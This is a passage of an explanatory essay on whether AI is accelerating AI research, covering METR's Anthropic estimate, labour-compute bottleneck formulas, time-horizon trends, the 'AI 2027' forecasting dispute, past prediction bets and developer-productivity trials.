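Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, another research group, used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

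In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the feedback inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

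A doubling of speed could be the start of an explosion if r is above 1, or the temporary jump that comes from adding AI labour if r is below 1. To tell which, METR would need to find out whether later improvements arrive even faster without additional outside inputs such as more chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

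### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that separates the two:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power both doubled, progress would double, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 46% faster. On this view, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80%.

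In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computers. Economists also use a more general formula that allows for a limit. With labour L, computing power C and equal weights, it is:

progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well labour can replace computing power. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(L × C), which has no limit. If ρ is negative, computing power eventually holds progress back, however much labour there is. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and computing power stays the same:

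| ρ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 24 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A company that had only doubled its research labour could hardly tell these rows apart, but their predictions of what a million times the labour would achieve differ by a factor of 500.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used about a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They fitted two models. In the first, labour could replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to continue. The second took account of the growing size of the largest AI models, because what works on a small AI model may not work on a large one. In that version, labour and computing power were complements, so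 a shortage of computers would hold progress back. The answer therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be, which their data did not establish.

Davidson thinks a very large AI workforce could find ways around the shortage, for example by designing smaller experiments, predicting results or stopping failed runs early. The experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn give this some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same scores, but the problems were small and well defined. Researchers at Epoch AI are more sceptical and argue that progress in algorithms has depended on the growth of computing power and may not continue without it.

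In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim, that good ideas become harder to find, and that a process with several inputs slows to the pace of the scarcest. One of his examples is Moore's law, which by the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Improvements did get harder, but 18-fold growth is only about four doublings of effort, and chips went through about 21 doublings over the same period, which makes r about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. The example supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks better, because chipmakers also needed ever more expensive factories, which more researchers could not have replaced.

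### Two curves through the same year

METR also produces the most widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and estimates the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures a task's difficulty for people, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. The tasks need less background knowledge than most professional work.

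In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. In one forecast, every later doubling takes 3.6 months too. In the other, each takes 10% less time than the last, so all the doublings together take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes:

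| Months from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 |
| 24 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 320 | 130,000 |
| 36 | 1,000 | Infinite |

An AI system with an infinite horizon would have at least an even chance of completing this kind of task, however long a person would need, but it would not be infinitely capable.

After a year the forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake, and correcting it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

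Some of these errors matter less for the trend because they affect all the models in a similar way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Even so, a doubling time 10% shorter than 3.6 months would make the two forecasts hard to tell apart, because steady growth would then lengthen the horizon 13-fold in a year, almost as much as the accelerating curve.

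A constant doubling time of 3.1 months would give the same total growth over the year as the accelerating curve. The gap between the two curves would be largest around the middle of the year, at about 14%. If METR measured a dozen models during the year, each with a random error of up to a factor of two either way, the bend in the accelerating curve would be only about half its standard error. METR would need to measure around 300 models to detect the bend with reasonable confidence.

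A dozen models spread over two years would be enough to settle the question, because the bend would be about seven times as large. But if the curve was accelerating, a system that started with 27-hour tasks could by then do tasks that take a person more than 18 years of full-time work, so most of the change would have happened before the data could show it.

Real data have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to METR's results. They match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR preferred a constant doubling time because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for a hyperbola after comparing AI systems' success rates with people's, which also fall as tasks get longer.

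The choice of scale adds to the uncertainty. A time horizon that grows from 3 to 30 minutes and then to 5 hours has grown tenfold twice, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first step is much easier for AI systems. Across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI systems hardly changed between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, so progress through that range would look fast even if the systems were improving steadily. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that nobody can establish whether AI capability is accelerating or slowing down without a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement. That seems right about capability in general, but forecasters can still ask when AI systems will be able to complete a task of a given length.

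### The dispute over "AI 2027"

On the accelerating curve in this example, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same reduction used in a well-known forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. One of the models behind it extended METR's time horizons to estimate when an AI system could do the work of the best programmers, and gave substantial weight to a curve with this 10% reduction.

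In June 2025 a writer known as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected that the curve's starting point hardly affected the date it produced. The first doubling time and the 10% alone determine when the horizon becomes infinite. In the example above, this takes 36 months whether the horizon starts at 27 hours or 27 seconds. Titotal also showed that the curve matched earlier data poorly when extended backwards, and argued that the choice of curve had too little justification.

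Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, which moved its dates later. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that people can complete some very long projects, so an AI system that matched them at everything would have an extremely long or infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. He also thought that longer tasks might need few new skills, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

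These reasons are believable, but they concern tasks much longer than METR had tested. Within the tested range, Fithian found that each doubling of task length above 30 minutes added about the same difficulty, which gives no sign that later doublings get easier. Titotal therefore seems right that the 10% came from the authors' judgement, not the data. But anyone who extends a constant doubling time for years is also relying on judgement, because the data don't establish zero per cent either. Titotal and Lifland also disagreed about whether people should act on such a model. Titotal thought its polish gave readers too much confidence, while Lifland thought that people who ignore forecasts of this kind are still betting on some view of the future.

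Later results gave each side some support. In a discussion on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a reader noted that GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 25 minutes 80% of the time, while the accelerating curve in "AI 2027" reached four hours by the end of that year. This was strong evidence against that particular curve. But by early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning (training by reward). A supporter of the accelerating curve can change its date rather than abandon it, just as the population data allowed a doomsday in 2100.

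### What would narrow the range

Forecasters could make the curves easier to test by stating their settings in advance and comparing growth rates as well as totals. For the two forecasts that start with a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow another tenfold in the second year on the constant curve and about 96-fold on the accelerating one. The accelerating curve's doubling time falls from 2.4 months to 1.2 during that year.

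That test needs reliable measurements of very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. He also asked METR for data on whether stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks, since that could change the doubling time. METR could collect better times, but timing people on months-long tasks would be slow and expensive.

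Other measures don't depend on how long tasks take people. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict text from a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining but before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Using a fixed sample makes this a cleaner comparison than using a changing set of tasks. But better methods, more computing power or training data that resembled OpenAI's code could each have produced the improvement, so outsiders would need to know what went into each model to identify the cause.

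Records of AI systems at work would show whether gains on tests carry over to research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI systems remain that much weaker at real research than on tests, a model that uses test results in the research equation will overstate the feedback. But a constant gap would only delay an explosion, so the growth rate of the horizon for real work matters more. Naam says OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

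The most useful data may be the companies' own records of staff, AI use and computing power for experiments, which would help researchers estimate both r and ρ. Outsiders can rarely see these records. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A company could also test the computing bottleneck without waiting for a vast AI workforce, by giving a team a hundredth of its usual computing power. In the formula for labour and computing power, this creates the same imbalance as giving the team a hundred times the labour. If ρ is zero, the team's progress should fall to 10% of its normal rate. If ρ is −0.4, it should fall to about 4%, and if ρ is −1, to about 2%. Those results are much further apart than those from doubling the company's researchers. But the team would have to work on problems that matter for the largest models, because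 Whitfill and Wu's two answers differed over that.

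## How have the arguments about rapid AI progress fared so far?

Nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion or shown that one can't happen. But the arguments about it led people to make nearer-term predictions, and some of those can now be checked. Several date from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, and others are forecasts made since 2021, often as exact numbers. Some predicted faster progress than actually occurred, and others predicted slower progress.

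### The 2008 debate eighteen years later

In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had advanced much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. The two drew different lessons from this. Yudkowsky said he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". Because he was answering someone who expected slow progress, he had concentrated on his most powerful argument for speed and overlooked the duller route that companies took, training larger networks. He partly blamed the audience for taking Hanson's objections so seriously that he focused on persuading people and thought too little about how he might be wrong in either direction. He added that he had only ever offered self-improvement as the way AI would go far beyond human level, not as the way it would reach human level.

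Ngo thought the surprise should reduce confidence in the argument itself. If somebody had told them in 2008 that an unexpected revolution was coming in AI, he said, they should have considered self-improvement less important to the future of AI, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Another surprise could similarly weaken Yudkowsky's current arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that one might come, but he thought expecting a particular surprise with particular benefits was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had matched.

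Ngo's lesson seems right, but it doesn't show which way to adjust a forecast. Someone who trusted Yudkowsky's argument less in 2008, and therefore expected slower progress, would have made a less accurate forecast than he did.

Some of Yudkowsky's other claims from 2008 are easier to check. He thought it unlikely that programmers would get an AI that couldn't redesign itself to somewhat above human level, and that it would then keep improving smoothly. Something close to this has happened on many tasks, although an intelligence explosion could still follow. He also expected a self-improving system either to stall or to take off too fast for people to follow. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research at a pace people can still follow, but this is only mild evidence against him because people still direct the work. He did better in doubting that anyone could build an AI that did biology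 research as people do but couldn't learn many other jobs. Today's leading models write code, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

Hanson's record is also mixed. The route to human-level AI he described in most detail was to scan a human brain and run a copy on a computer. He also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, because he thought AI systems needed knowledge more than a clever design. Neither approach produced today's systems. He was partly right about knowledge, since language models learn from enormous amounts of text, but nobody has to enter that knowledge fact by fact. He also doubted that a single project would suddenly leave everyone else behind, and that view has held up better, as several companies still have models of similar ability.

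Neither of them predicted that larger language models would work so well. In another part of the dialogue, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any and said his theory wasn't supposed to provide them. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for "something like an advance prediction" of what the language model GPT-3 could do.

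Yudkowsky then guessed that a neural network without much general intelligence would be worse at science than even a person of very low ability. Ngo called this a strong prediction. AI systems have since done far better than that, but Yudkowsky could reply that they have general intelligence. Without an agreed way to measure general intelligence, nobody can say whether the prediction failed.

### Odds on an Olympiad gold medal

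Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI progress to speed up more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. In November 2021 the two looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold level in July 2025.

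Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, had worked out beforehand how much either result should count, taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%:

Bayes factor for Yudkowsky if an AI reaches gold = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Bayes factor for Christiano if none does = 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

Someone who trusted the two equally before should therefore now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Reaching odds of more than 100 to 1 would take seven independent results of this strength.

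Even a factor of two is probably too much, because it compares two probabilities and not the theories behind them. Christiano wrote that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on AI systems that prove theorems. One reader thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had studied the question for long. Another reader gave a 30% chance of gold and called it "just an intuition". By the same arithmetic, the result favours that reader over Christiano by 3.75 to 1, even though the reader's forecast didn't rest on a theory.

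Christiano did commit to changing his mind about larger questions. If an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change corresponds to a Bayes factor of about two. This is a good way to use a forecast, because he chose the size of the update before he knew which side the result would help.

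Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding better tests. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double over a four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was close.

### A tournament for forecasters

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares their answers with the results of the first 38 questions, out of 172. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI systems actually achieved:

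| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from better language models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

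Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

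Neither group's typical member beat a simple program that extended current trends, or one that assumed nothing would change. This somewhat supports Hanson's preference for familiar patterns over new theories. But the programs did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Their success doesn't show that a trend will continue once AI systems do most of the research.

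The results also provide little basis for deciding which group to trust on the danger from AI. The specialists were more worried, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The participants who forecast the near future most accurately did not share a particular view of the long-term risks.

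### Developers who felt faster

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the work of improving AI, much of which is programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI speeds up programming. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The tools were the best available between February and June 2025.

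The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several were specific to large, mature projects that the developers already knew very well, so the result doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. Earlier experiments with small, artificial tasks had found large time savings, including one of 56%. Still, the trial fits Hanson's observation that tools for building better tools didn't make Engelbart's team extraordinarily productive. It also shows that people can be badly wrong about whether a tool has helped them, even right after using it.

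METR, where Becker and colleagues worked, began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

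METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the experiment measured, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work well. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer holds back those three, the measured saving will be 10%, when the true figure is 31%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

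The second trial is therefore weak evidence that AI had started to save these developers time, and weaker evidence about how much.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models throughout their research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of this. Some observers think full automation is coming and could rapidly accelerate AI progress. Others regard the models as ordinary software tools that are better than the previous ones. To decide between these views, people need to know whether progress has sped up and whether AI is the reason.

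The best evidence that progress has sped up is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

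Such estimates depend partly on when the faster period is assumed to begin. Anthropic analysed its own models up to April 2026 and found a speed-up of 1.86 times if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it came one model later. The second figure relies heavily on a single very capable model, Mythos Preview. METR had more models to analyse, including unreleased ones.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These numbers agree well, but they all come from Anthropic's data, so they don't confirm one another as results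 from separate companies would.

Many forecasters had expected less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. How far off Greenblatt was depends on the analysis. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. But when METR included other companies' models, its figure fell to 1.4, and 80% of that increase would put AI's contribution at 1.32, just above Greenblatt's range.

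Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, whose accelerating curve greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI could complete by the end of 2025. Both judgements could be right, because one concerns the speed of research and the other performance on tests.

If AI caused most of the speed-up, that supports Yudkowsky's view that research would go faster once computers did much of it. A twofold gain is much weaker evidence for his larger claim that progress would then explode. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

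Faster coding can easily fail to make research much faster. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a research project, an AI that wrote it instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast, since the other 70% would take as long as before. Thorstad and others expect this kind of bottleneck to limit an intelligence explosion.

AI companies have a financial reason to emphasise self-improvement, so measurements deserve more weight than their executives' statements. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending.

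OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. It also tracks an index of OpenAI's models' capabilities, and describes the agents' performance as uneven. The index is the most relevant of these measures because, as Becker and colleagues pointed out, AI can increase the amount of code without anyone getting more done.

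AI systems still seem much weaker at inventing methods than at improving them. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a leading model chose experiments more efficiently than experts when the goal was a fixed score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents the harder task of discovering a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's benefit, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the agents might do better on another. But if the result is typical, people still supply many of the ideas, and a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks could overstate how close AI is to improving itself without people.
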